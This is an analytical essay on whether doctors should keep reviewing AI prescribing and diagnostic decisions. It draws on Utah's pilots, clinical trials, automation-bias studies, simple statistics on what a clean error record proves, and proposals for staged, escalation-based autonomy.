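In all of Utah's pilots, doctors approve every prescription at first, on the assumption that this makes the AI's decisions safer. Medical computing has long relied on the idea that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, calls this the "fundamental theorem of informatics". Experiments now give good reason to doubt that it is true for every task.

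### The case for removing the reviewer

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued against review in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026). They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what guidelines recommend and managing chronic diseases. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, human corrections tend to lower its accuracy. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for at least some medical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

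In an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. It makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, so even a perfect reviewer could prevent only one. A reviewer who wrongly overturned 1% of the correct decisions would add about ten. By the formula for the value of review, this review does more harm than good if every error is equally harmful. But the review is well worth having if it stops the AI from giving a live vaccine to a patient on chemotherapy, and each of the reviewer's ten mistakes only delays a flu shot by a week.

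Emanuel and the other authors give two reasons to expect doctors to correct AI poorly. People often distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies found this "algorithm aversion", and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they would need to correct it. The authors see a possible parallel in chess, where by 2017 AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But the comparison is limited because a doctor may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, while both chess players see the whole board.

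Two of the four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a good reason to check the studies they cite, though it doesn't make them wrong. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Much of their own evidence also comes from models that newer ones have replaced. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

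### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the essay's main evidence. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, each of which measured how well people and AI did separately and together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The paper reports differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways.

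On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but adding AI raised it by 0.46 when people were better alone.

Two of the experiments used the same design with different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, a doctor's review is most useful for decisions the doctor could have made well without the AI.

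The analysis supports the JAMA argument about accuracy, though results varied greatly between experiments, most of which were not medical. The method also slightly favours working alone, because it compares each team with the person or the AI, whichever scored higher alone in that experiment. The higher scorer was sometimes just lucky, though luck matters less when the AI scores far higher than the person.

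Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

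A 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. A clinic whose doctors now work alone should therefore expect to gain from AI decision support. Whether it would gain more by removing the doctor depends on how good the AI is at the task.

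#### Three trials with GPT-4

Three randomized trials gave doctors written cases and access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, and graders scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next in five cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the six diagnostic cases with 70 other doctors and a customized GPT-4, which produced its own analysis and then showed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

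| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Next steps, ordinary GPT-4 | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

(The first two rows give median scores and the third gives averages. In the third, doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they answered first.)

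In the first trial, from 2024, the AI did much better than the doctors, but using it barely helped them. Only 16% of them used such tools weekly, and they had to work out for themselves what to ask. The customized version gave doctors most of the missing benefit on the same cases, so the 2024 result partly reflects a poor way of working with the AI. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with AI and AI alone, but their score for AI alone comes from only 30 answers, too few to rule out a modest gap.

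Even in the better design, where doctors answered before seeing the AI's view, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them first, and 3% if it hadn't. A second opinion is a better check if neither side has seen the other's answer.

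In these trials, doctors worked through each case with an AI's help. In Utah's first phase, a doctor approves or rejects a finished recommendation, which takes less thought. The analysis of 52 studies suggests this difference could matter. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

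### AI against doctors

Some of the most impressive results come from studies in which the AI worked without a reviewer. The best known was published in *Science* in April 2026, following an earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The study tested OpenAI's o1 models on written cases and on the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. In the published version, which covered 76 emergency cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses at triage, the first quick assessment, included the right diagnosis or a very close one 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced doctors. The doctors who graded the answers didn't know which came from the AI.

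The AI's advantage was largest when the least information was available. In the earlier version, with its 79 emergency cases, the AI led the better doctor by 11 percentage points at triage and by four at admission. On the five cases about next steps, the AI's median score was 86%, about twice that of GPT-4 or of doctors who used GPT-4.

These results show that AI can be better than doctors at some diagnostic tasks, which is the condition the JAMA argument depends on. No doctor checked the AI's answers, so the results don't show what difference a review would have made. One of the researchers told Michigan Public, in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, that the team doesn't think the results justify replacing doctors. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points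 out that the study didn't analyse which patients the AI got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among, say, older patients or those who speak little English, a hospital could have doctors review those patients' cases.

In a 2026 study in Nature, an autonomous system called MIRA questioned simulated patients, ordered tests and planned treatment in a mock hospital records system. Across 311 cases, it made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for doctors.

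The comparison may not have been fair to doctors. The journal's peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* contains the referees' comments on the first version, which the researchers later revised. The comparison included only six doctors, four of them still in training, and none was a board-certified emergency physician. In the first version, the AI scored 94.6% on continuing patients' existing medicines and the doctors scored 5.1%, but doctors who wrote "continue home meds", a normal hospital instruction, had been given zero.

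The referees also noted that every patient had one of eight known conditions and needed hospital admission. Software used in primary care without a clinician's review will have to assess many people who need no treatment, and this study couldn't show whether MIRA would avoid treating them.

### Better diagnoses, same outcomes

In a trial that measured patient outcomes at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, clinicians made the decisions and an AI checked them, reversing the usual roles. The clinicians were clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. According to ReachMD, the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it.

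Reviewers who didn't know which group the notes came from judged the diagnoses more appropriate and the treatment plans sounder in the AI group, according to epocrates. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI may still have helped a little. Treatment failed so rarely that even 9,691 patients were too few to detect a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the AI could have prevented nearly a fifth of failures without the trial detecting it. Some benefits, such as an earlier diagnosis of a heart defect, might also take more than two weeks to appear.

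The trial gives reason not to treat diagnostic scores as a measure of safety. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* compares these scores with older measures of healthcare quality, which hospitals often improved without making patients healthier. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects many of an AI's diagnoses may not change what happens to patients.

### How review fails

Reviewers can accept a wrong answer, reject a right one, stop paying attention, run out of time or lose the ability to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews much of the research on these problems.

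Automation bias affects even experts. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' share fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong, far more than a real product would, so the drop in practice could be smaller. An AI's failure to mark a cancer can also mislead people. In another experiment, ten British readers found 71% of certain cancers without AI and 39% with an AI that had failed to mark them. Training may not solve the problem, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse after seeing an AI's mistakes.

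Clinicians can also make the opposite error and override an AI that is right. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them. Giving them its results didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the AI too little weight. Reviewers need a way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, because telling them to trust it more would reduce this problem but worsen automation bias.

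Too many warnings also wear people out. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, or roughly seven for each real one, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The study didn't measure how often doctors ignored the alerts, but doctors who have just dismissed several false alarms will probably check the next one less carefully. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, experts judged more than 90% of a sample of serious alerts to be safe and appropriate.

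Time is another limit. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of nearly nine minutes on each case. At that pace, a doctor would need about six hours to review 40 prescriptions. Busy reviewers may also benefit less from the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, the benefit of AI help seemed to shrink as doctors' workload grew, although this could have been chance.

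The best evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from four Polish centres that introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI might not be the cause. If it was, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch its AI's mistakes should have them practise regularly without it.

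### What a reviewer can add

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which details to include. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to let language models diagnose without oversight, even though GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors in their trial.

A written case can miss what an examination would find. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh in a baby's chest that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound on any other day. But the software couldn't hear the baby's heart, so to make the decision from the notes alone, it would have needed someone to listen and write down the result.

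Doctors and AI also make different mistakes. According to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*, Zöller and colleagues found that groups of AI models outperformed 85% of individual doctors, yet doctors often knew the answer when the AI failed. Pooling diagnoses from both gave the best results. Pooling avoids some problems of review, because no one has to decide whether to override anyone else. But a doctor must still diagnose every case, so it saves no labour.

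A person's contribution may be larger when there is no single right answer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care. They gave high marks for medical validity to 85% of the AI drafts that doctors had revised, 65% of the explanations that doctors wrote alone, and 53% of those that AI wrote alone. The scenarios were invented, so the ratings don't show whether the revised drafts would serve real families better.

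The American Medical Association (AMA) makes a broader case for doctors. Under the framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, doctors are responsible for "making decisions that reflect each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals", as Southwick reports. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that doctors have to be "in the loop" because healthcare is about people. He doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

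That argument is persuasive for chest pain, where the patient may be frightened, the diagnosis is uncertain and someone has to act within minutes. It is much less persuasive for a healthy adult's flu vaccine. A doctor who approves 40 such vaccines from a screen learns nothing about the patients' goals. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome because it represents doctors, whose work is in question. Its framework describes responsibilities that doctors should keep, but they could fulfil many of them without approving each routine decision.

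### Simple decisions with explicit rules

In most of these experiments, participants had to choose a diagnosis from many possibilities. A vaccine decision has only two possible answers, and the rule for choosing between them is public. If a rule engine applies the rule correctly, a reviewer with the same facts can only confirm the answer or replace it with a wrong one.

A reviewer can still supply missing facts, as the clinicians in the TACTiC statin study did. If they had seen only what people typed in, they would have had little reason to disagree with the app.

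Review can also stop a good decision from taking effect. In one hospital trial, fewer patients got their vaccines when a doctor had to sign the computer's order.

For routine vaccines, it would therefore make sense to have a nurse or pharmacist check the facts and let the software apply the rule. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for dividing the work this way. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways that could explain the result.

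The reviewer's source of information matters more than their qualifications. An oncologist who knows that a patient started chemotherapy last week could prevent a fatal vaccination, but a remote doctor who reads only the software's summary couldn't, no matter how experienced. Software could also prompt reviewers who reject a recommendation to enter the fact behind their decision, then reapply the rule with that fact included. That would discourage overrides based only on distrust of the algorithm, although a nurse should always be able to stop because a patient looks ill.

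When a statin decision is borderline, a clinician could help by talking with the patient about their preferences, but just signing off after the software has decided wouldn't help.

### Every case, or only the escalated ones?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a doctor has 1,000 minutes to review them. With one minute for each case, the doctor corrects half of the errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. If the software instead escalates 200 cases to the doctor, there are five minutes for each. The doctor then gets right three-quarters of the escalated cases that the software would have got wrong, but still gets wrong 1% of those it would have got right.

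| Arrangement | Software errors that remain | Errors the doctor adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Doctor reviews every case | 10 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Escalation, with 12 of the 20 errors among the 200 cases | 11 | About 2 | About 13 |
| Escalation, with 4 of the 20 errors among the 200 cases | 17 | About 2 | About 19 |

Reviewing every case doesn't reduce the total number of errors here, because the doctor adds as many as they remove. Escalation works much better, but only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the last row, the software's selection of 200 cases is no better than a random one, and most of the benefit disappears. The comparison would also change if a reviewer could spend five minutes on every case, though few clinics could do that.

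Research on chest X-rays gives some support for escalation. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways to divide X-rays between doctors and an AI that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Having the AI read each image first and pass the uncertain ones to a doctor was more accurate than the doctor alone for eight of nine doctors, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team studied the 227 radiologists, proposes a similar division, in which doctors read the cases where the AI's reading is uncertain and see its advice only if they are unsure too.

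Sweden's MASAI trial offers stronger evidence for matching the amount of review to the risk. The trial included about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening, in which only one radiologist read low-risk mammograms, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial supports reducing review of low-risk cases but not eliminating it.

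A doctor could check a random sample of the cases the software doesn't escalate, ideally before seeing its answers, to find errors it made with high confidence. For prescriptions, Utah could compare full review with escalation only, once it has enough evidence to let the AI renew low-risk drugs alone. It could randomly assign renewals of allergy tablets, for example, to one or the other, then have an independent clinician interview a sample of patients from both groups a month later.

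## How could trust in decision support widen what is delegated?

Doctors who find that software is nearly always right tend to check it less, so a hospital can delegate a decision without anyone choosing to. A hospital can also reduce review openly because the evidence supports doing so. Both changes start from a record of good advice, so it matters how much that record can prove.

### From advice to delegation

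Suppose a clinic buys software that recommends dose changes for blood pressure drugs. At first, doctors open each patient's record before they approve a change. After six months they have accepted 490 of 500 recommendations, so they start approving them in batches between appointments. The manager notices that approvals take an hour a day and almost never change a recommendation. The clinic switches to checking one case in ten, after the patient has the new dose. A year later the checks have found no problems, and the clinic drops them. Someone then suggests letting the software add a second drug, since that is much like raising the dose of the first.

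Each step seems reasonable, but the evidence gets weaker, because the first few hundred approvals came from doctors who had looked at the patient's record and later ones from doctors who expected the software to be right.

This clinic is invented, but parts of the sequence appear in Utah. Under the state's agreements, doctors are to move from approving every prescription to checking a sample. Utah also relied partly on the AI's results in a different task when it approved Doctronic's prescription renewals. The company had compared its AI's treatment plans with doctors' plans in 500 urgent care cases and reported a 99.2% match. State officials said this result informed their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026).

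Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, such as a sore throat, whereas a prescription renewal depends on whether anything has changed for a patient with an existing problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* also reports that the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' only 80% of the time. So in at least 19 of every 100 cases, the plans matched even though the diagnoses didn't, perhaps because many minor illnesses call for the same rest and painkillers. Agreement on urgent care plans is therefore weak evidence that the AI would notice a reason to stop a blood thinner.

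People involved in the pilots are already considering further decisions that AI could make. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, gave pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of diagnoses routine enough for AI (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Matt Pavelle of Doctronic hopes AI will prescribe for strep throat, recurrent urinary tract infections and stable chronic conditions, according to the same magazine's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

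### When nobody announces the change

A hospital can widen delegation deliberately by having a named person decide to reduce review, publish the reasons and tell patients. Delegation can also widen unannounced if doctors stop checking the software's recommendations while the rules still require their approval. The software then makes the decisions, but patients and regulators believe that doctors do.

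Some pharmacies use software that screens prescriptions and hides warnings it rates as low-risk. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial, argues that pharmacists may come to take the absence of a warning as confirmation that a prescription is correct. The software would then in effect be approving every prescription it doesn't flag, although nobody has given it the authority to do so.

A company can also widen what its product does through updates. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, calls this "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she warns that once a hospital or state has accepted a tool, the company may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first faced.

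Doctors, too, have reason to object to unannounced changes. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn that a clinician who serves only as the last checkpoint can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for choices that the developer or hospital made earlier.

If the software is better than a hurried reviewer, patients may do just as well without the review. But the hospital won't know whether they do, because it has no plan for finding the errors that doctors used to catch. Patients who think a doctor has checked their prescription also have less reason to question it.

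A hospital can check whether review has become a formality by looking at its own records, which usually log when a doctor opens and approves a case. Four seconds may be enough to approve an allergy tablet, but it is probably too short for a blood thinner. Planting mistakes is a better test. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. A hospital could add invented patients to the review queue with wrong recommendations, such as an unsafe dose of a blood thinner for someone with failing kidneys, and count how many its doctors stop.

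### What a clean record can prove

Suppose doctors carefully check n of an AI's decisions and find no serious error. If the AI's true error rate is p, and errors occur independently, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

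p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases checked, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate of serious errors may be far lower than these limits. But Doctronic's original agreement required 250 cases before the AI could act alone, and even if none had a serious error, a rate of 1.2% would still be plausible. That is 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

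Under Legion Health's agreement for psychiatric drugs, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion could pass the first test with four disagreements, which would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%, and the second with nine, which would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%. Many disagreements would be minor, so the state needs a separate count of dangerous errors.

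Nolla's acne pilot requires that its AI miss no hard stops, such as pregnancy, before doctors reduce their review. But only patients who have a hard stop test whether the software notices them. If ten of the first 100 patients had one and the software caught all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such cases. (The exact 95% upper limit is 26%, while the 3/n approximation, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 30%.) Nolla could lower that limit to 1% by testing the software on 300 invented patients with hard stops, if it caught every one.

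Errors become much easier to miss once doctors check only a sample. Suppose software handles 10,000 renewals a year and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, or about ten a year. Doctors check a random 10% of the renewals. The chance that their 1,000 cases include at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In more than a third of years, the doctors would therefore find no errors in their sample, while about nine patients outside it received a seriously wrong renewal. If they checked only 5% of renewals, the lower end of the range in Doctronic's agreement, their chance of seeing an error in a given year would fall to 39%. Both figures assume that doctors recognise every error they see.

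Sampling by risk can work better. If all ten errors were among 500 renewals of blood thinners, doctors could find them by reviewing those 500 cases, which would be half as much work as reviewing the random sample.

### Why agreement isn't correctness

Agreement between doctors and an AI can rise because the AI has improved or because the doctors are checking it less carefully. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors never overturn a correct decision. If they catch half of the errors, they agree with the AI 99% of the time. If they hurry and catch only a tenth, agreement rises to 99.8%, although the AI is no better. Under a threshold of more than 99%, like Legion's, the AI would advance only when the doctors hurried. Automation bias, which affects even experienced radiologists, raises the agreement rate in the same way.

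Agreement can also be high because most cases are easy. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, software that approves everything will pass a 95% agreement threshold.

Utah officials told the medical licensing board that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark, since doctors who often disagree with each other can't all agree with the AI. But doctors can share a bad habit, such as renewing spironolactone without asking for a recent potassium test. If most of them do this, an AI that doesn't ask either will agree with them and be wrong in the same cases.

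Checking whether the decisions were right requires information that the AI and its reviewers didn't have. For spironolactone, the clinic could test potassium levels in a random sample of patients a month after renewal and count how many were dangerous.

The same problem affects calibration, which depends on how often the software was right at each level of confidence. If "right" means only that a doctor agreed, the software may learn to predict doctors' approval instead of the correct answer. High confidence also takes many cases to verify. By the 3/n rule, verifying that the software is right 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 carefully checked cases without an error.

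Fixed limits are easier to test than confidence scores. LaRocco and colleagues want calibrated confidence to be a minimum requirement, but they acknowledge the objection that it may be unstable in real patients and that a narrow scope and conservative design might be enough. The objection has some force for prescription renewals, because a rule that refers every patient without a recent kidney test to a clinician doesn't depend on confidence. Confidence scores are more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a rule for.

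### Why trust may not transfer

A record of 1,000 renewals without an error may include only 20 patients over 80 with kidney disease. The error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. An online service's first users may also be younger, healthier and better at describing their symptoms than later users, so the error rate could rise as the service grows.

The decisions proposed next, though described as routine, differ from renewals because they require a diagnosis. Symptoms alone can't reliably distinguish strep throat from a viral infection, so the AI would usually need a swab result. A doctor can often diagnose a simple urinary infection in a healthy woman from her symptoms, but fever and back pain suggest that the infection has reached the kidneys. Pink eye usually clears up without treatment, but in someone who wears contact lenses, a painful red eye could be an infection that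 threatens their sight. An AI could have renewed blood pressure pills for years without error and never faced any of these problems.

Each unnecessary course of antibiotics also helps resistant bacteria spread, which mostly harms people other than the patient. If the doctors and the AI both prescribe antibiotics too readily, they will agree with each other, so measuring their agreement won't reveal this harm.

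Similarity to an earlier task can be a good reason to test software on a new one, but the new task needs its own period in which clinicians review the software's decisions before they take effect.

### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues asked the 136 US prescribers in their survey whether they would support AI agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off.

| Type of prescription | Support, for patients without complex conditions | Support, for medically complex patients |
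|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk or high-risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

The 23.5% is about 32 people, so chance alone could shift it by seven percentage points either way. LaRocco and colleagues recruited through email lists, mostly reached one hospital system, and may have heard more from people with strong views. They expect some bias towards negative answers. However, the respondents knew the technology, since 86% used AI at work. The survey is better evidence that prescribers distinguish low-risk refills from everything else than of the exact level of support.

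The respondents insisted on calibrated escalation, but the researchers asked about support before they introduced escalation, and didn't ask again afterwards. The results therefore don't establish whether this insistence amounts to conditional approval, or how many opponents escalation would win over.

Respondents also disagreed about who should set the confidence threshold that triggers escalation. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar outside body. The preference for an outside body is reasonable because the company has a financial interest in escalating less.

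One respondent said dropping review could cause a problem even if the AI makes no errors, because refill requests remind doctors how long it has been since they saw a patient. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Doctronic doesn't notify the patient's primary care provider about a renewal, although it sends the data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it. A doctor who no longer gets the request may not notice that a patient is overdue for a visit.

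### What patients want

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. About 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used in their care, and 63% wanted more say over whether it is used, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

In the same survey, 81% of respondents wanted to know if AI made a diagnosis, and 64% wanted to know if it ordered prescription refills from a pharmacy. Ordering refills sounds like paperwork, so the second figure might be higher for an AI that decides whether the patient should get the refill.

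Nearly half of respondents (46%) weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Patients would therefore struggle to notice a change on their own, so a hospital that wants their trust has to tell them about it.

Americans have also become less open to medical AI. In January 2026 SSRS, a polling company, surveyed 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center. It found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. AI improved greatly over those two years, so better technology doesn't automatically increase public trust.

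In another survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly half of respondents weren't comfortable with a doctor using AI instead of independent judgement, and only about a third were, according to Medical Economics.

How a doctor uses AI also seems to affect patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, with 570 participants, the AI's suggested diagnosis reduced trust when the doctor saw it while examining the images, but not when the doctor assessed the images first.

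The differences were small, the visits were imagined, and people were about as willing to follow the doctor's advice either way. But the experiments suggest patients value a doctor's independent judgement, which is lost when doctors sign without checking. The surveys don't show what people would choose if the alternative were a long wait. Someone who would rather have a doctor's opinion might still let an AI renew a prescription tonight instead of running out of pills.

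### Pressures in both directions

The shortage of clinicians is the best argument for delegating more. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

Cost also favors delegating more, but it's a less reliable guide to what helps patients. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, proposed a separate payment category for clinical software. Holland & Knight points out that most of the cost of autonomous software comes before anyone uses it, and each extra use costs little. Paying for every use could therefore increase use and spending without a clear benefit. Poorer patients may also get the software first because it's cheap rather than because it helps them. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician who thinks AI renewals aren't especially risky, worries that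 they could become the default for people on Medicaid, the program for those with low incomes, while wealthier patients keep their doctors.

Companies have said openly that they want to expand. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety but hopes to add some, including diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the class that contains popular weight-loss injections. His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told the Inquirer that AI could order tests and analyse the results, letting each doctor manage thousands more patients. Utah has also asked its medical licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, which even careful officials could struggle to examine thoroughly.

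Doctors and pharmacists object. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical licensing board, told the Inquirer that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed. A pharmacy editorial, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, argues that current evidence may support supervised use in some settings but doesn't justify autonomous prescribing. That conclusion fits the evidence on language models that choose drugs, but it fits rule-based insulin dosing less well, since trials there have shown benefits.

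Health workers' economic fears probably explain part of the opposition, and Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, considers them the main cause. But in LaRocco and colleagues' survey, support fell from 23.5% for low-risk refills to 5% or less for high-risk ones. Concern about safety explains that drop better than economic fears do, because doctors' incomes barely depend on which drug they refill.

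A serious incident could also reverse the expansion. Daniel Aaron, of the University of Utah's law school, warns in the Inquirer that companies that move ahead of the evidence risk losing public trust and provoking a backlash. The backlash might not be proportionate to the harm. One death after an AI renewed a blood thinner would make national news, while strokes among people who ran out of the same drug would attract little attention. A pilot could then close even though it had prevented more harm than it caused. Shortages and commercial plans can also keep an unsafe program going, so it makes sense to settle the criteria for continuing or closing a program before either pressure builds.

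### Staged autonomy

Under staged autonomy, software gets more authority only after meeting set criteria, and loses it if its performance worsens. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* proposes three levels, in which software first flags possible problems, then recommends actions for people to review, and finally acts directly within narrow, defined uses under continued supervision. Utah's pilots apply a similar idea to prescriptions, and the state is considering a "digital residency" for AI, modelled on how doctors train.

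According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and the evidence required rises with the risk. Nolla's pilot needs 95% agreement to start acne treatments, while Legion's needs more than 98% to renew psychiatric drugs. The difference is defensible because a choice between two acne gels leaves more room for harmless disagreement. Doctronic's agreement sets no such threshold.

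A fuller plan for renewing common blood pressure pills might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Criteria fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| From prior review to checking every case afterwards | No serious error in 1,000 cases; doctors stop at least 80% of planted errors; the software catches all 300 test patients whose renewals it should refuse |
| From checking every case to a 10% sample | No serious error in 3,000 more cases; patients' blood tests and hospital admissions are no worse than with usual care |
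| Back to prior review | Two serious errors in a year's sample, or one serious preventable injury |
| Back to the beginning | A new group of drugs, a new type of patient or a major software update |

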